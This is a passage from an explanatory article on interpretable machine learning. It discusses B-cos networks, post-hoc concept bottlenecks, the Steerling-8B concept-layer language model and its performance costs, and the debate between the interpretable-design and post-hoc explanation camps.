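Each pixel's contribution to a class is its value times its entry in $W(x)$, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Ordinary networks often reduce to a similar weighted sum for a single image, but maps of their weights usually look like noise. In a B-cos network, a unit produces its largest output when its weights match the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the images. Böhle and colleagues reported accuracy similar to that of common networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

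The matrix is exact for one image only, and the process that produces it stays opaque. A single unit with $B=2$, inputs of 3 and 4, and weights of 1 and 0 has a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8 and its effective weights are 0.6 and 0. If the first input doubled to 6, keeping these effective weights fixed would give an output of 3.6, but the real output is about 5.0 because the inputs now match the weights better. The map also assigns no contribution to the second input, although changing that input would change the cosine. Like a list of Shapley values, a B-cos explanation therefore can't replace running the network again.

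### Adding a concept layer to a trained network

Post-hoc concept bottlenecks apply the idea of a readable layer to a network that somebody has already trained. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou proposed the design in 2022. For each concept, the developer collects images with and without it and finds the direction $c_i$ in the network's internal activations that separates the two groups, much as the concept test TCAV does. For a new image with activations $h$, the concept score is

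$$\hat c_i=\frac{h^{\top}c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}$$

She then fits a sparse linear model that predicts the label from these scores. The original network's weights don't change, and she doesn't need concept labels for its training data.

This often lowers accuracy, because the chosen concepts leave out information the original network used. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore added a correction calculated directly from $h$, which recovers most of the lost accuracy. But nobody can interpret the correction, so the recovered accuracy comes from an opaque part of the model that runs alongside the readable one.

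This can either replace the black box or explain it, depending on which output people use. If a hospital bases its diagnoses on the new linear layer without the correction, the weights doctors read are the ones that produced the diagnosis. If it keeps the original network's diagnoses and shows doctors the new layer alongside them, the layer is a surrogate, and Rudin's fidelity objection applies in full.

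The concepts need testing in either case. Some later methods, called label-free bottlenecks, take their concepts from other models instead of human annotators. Saralajew and colleagues cite a test by Jeon and colleagues in which these models' concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after the researchers deleted the image region showing the concept.

### A language model with a concept layer

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, August 2026) extends the concept bottleneck to text with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company builds inherently interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability requires little sacrifice and that post-hoc methods are inadequate. Julius Adebayo, who ran the planted-fault experiments on saliency maps, is the last author.

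To get the concepts they needed to train Steerling-8B, its developers had another language model tag 44 million short passages, then merged the 14 million distinct tags into more than 33,000 named concepts. They trained a third model to label the training text with these concepts. They also had Steerling-8B learn about three times as many unnamed concepts on its own.

A standard language model scores every possible next word from its final activation vector $h$. Steerling-8B first rewrites $h$ as a sum:

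$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

$\hat k$ comes from the named concepts, $\hat u$ from the unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the last layer is linear, the score for a word $y$ splits exactly into the same three parts:

$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ holds the weights for that word. In the final design, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position. The transformer that produces $h$ remains as opaque as any other, and the paper doesn't claim that people can understand the entire model.

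The paper's headline measure of how much the concepts explain counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. Suppose the score for "goal" is 6.0, with 3.5 from named concepts such as football, 2.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder, $\varepsilon$. The measure would be 92%, although named concepts supply only 58% of the score. For Steerling-8B, it was 87.6% before instruction training and 89.3% after. The developers tried removing $\varepsilon$, which would have raised the measure to 100% automatically, but they put it back because the model's abilities suffered.

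### What the concept layer costs

The paper reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of comparable open models on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That describes the base model. The gap is wider after instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests:

| Stage | Steerling-8B | Average of peers | Range of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
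| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2–67.3 |
| After instruction training, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9–55.4 |

After instruction training, Steerling-8B is about 26% below the average. Neither row isolates how much performance is lost to interpretability, because the peers differ in both training data and computation. The peers are also small models from 2023 to early 2025, far behind the leading systems of 2026.

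A better test in the same paper compares smaller models with and without the concept layer, trained on the same data with amounts of computation that span a factor of about 1,000. The paper concludes that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. The trend may be too favorable, as the paper partly acknowledges, because the concept library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but about 4% at 8 billion. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper. An otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the layer would settle how much the layer reduces performance at that size, but none of the peer models fits that description.

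### Why Guide Labs rejects post-hoc explanation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, within a stated tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta\ell_y-\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y|\le\xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change in a word's score and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y$ is the change the attribution implies. The intervention must also be of a kind that appeared in training. Otherwise the result shows how the model extrapolates rather than how it normally works.

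The paper argues that standard training guarantees neither condition. It gives familiar reasons, including that probes can find information the model doesn't use and that perturbation methods run the model on inputs unlike its training data. It adds that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds can find different features.

This is a good argument against assuming that an attribution is faithful, but it doesn't show that post-hoc attributions are unfaithful, and the paper accepts that each method can succeed. An auditor can check the agreement condition by intervening and comparing the result with the prediction, as researchers did when they pasted a source tag onto a photograph of a car.

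Steerling-8B's guarantee is also narrower than it may sound, because the sum is exact only for the last step. When the developers added a concept's direction to earlier layers of a late pretraining checkpoint, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the addition. They had to train the model specifically to respond to these additions.

The developers use Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, to show which words in a prompt mattered. They argue that it is valid here because Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so a mask represents "no information" to the model. This makes a mask a much better reference point than an arbitrary one. But Integrated Gradients also averages over a path of mixtures between a mask and a word, and the training described in the paper uses only masks and words. The claim that the whole path resembles the model's training inputs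 therefore seems too strong.

Leakage could also affect the language model; the paper's example is a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. A reader could correctly predict the effect of changing that concept from the numbers but would be misled by its name. To discourage leakage, the developers often replaced the model's predictions with the true concept labels early in training, but they phased that out. None of their four interpretability measures directly tests whether the named concepts carry extra information, and a model can detect a concept correctly and still leak, as the two curved beaks showed.

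### What the two camps now share

Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, distinguishes strong from moderate interpretability by design. The strong form uses a simple model, such as a regression or a small decision tree, while the moderate form combines deep learning with readable components. He doubts that the strong form can match the best networks on medical images and is more hopeful about the moderate form. Rudin and colleagues draw a similar line between fully and partially interpretable models, and usually prefer full interpretability for tabular data.

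Once deep networks count as partially interpretable, the boundary between the camps is harder to locate. Grote asks whether an explanation's faithfulness depends on whether an attention map is built into the last layers or added on top of them. It can, because a built-in map may be part of the calculation that produces the output, while an added map has to be checked against that calculation. But the bird models show that a built-in component can still represent something other than its label.

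The two camps also partly agree about when to use a black box. Rudin accepts black boxes for exploring data, and Grote also separates discovery from use. He suggests that researchers could begin with a complex model trained on everything available, then remove much of its complexity once they have ruled out some of the model's hypotheses.

Practice has moved in the same direction. Biecek and Samek want developers to use explanation tools on simple models too, and Margeloiu and colleagues did something similar when they made saliency maps for concept bottleneck models. The InterpretML package, best known for its additive models, also provides LIME and SHAP for black boxes, so an analyst can fit both kinds of model to the same table and compare them without changing tools.

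### What each camp still denies

Rudin and colleagues describe a "chasm" between interpretable machine learning and explainable AI, and deny that the first is a branch of the second. They also deny a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, even for images, and expect an interpretable robotic surgeon to be as good as a black-box one. For high-stakes decisions, they reject a black box with post-hoc explanations wherever an interpretable model is possible.

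Biecek and Samek reject a neat division between interpretable models and black boxes, so they think people who choose a simple model still need explanation tools. Hatherley and colleagues hold that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Guide Labs, by contrast, calls an attribution inherently interpretable only if the quantities it refers to are part of the model's calculation.
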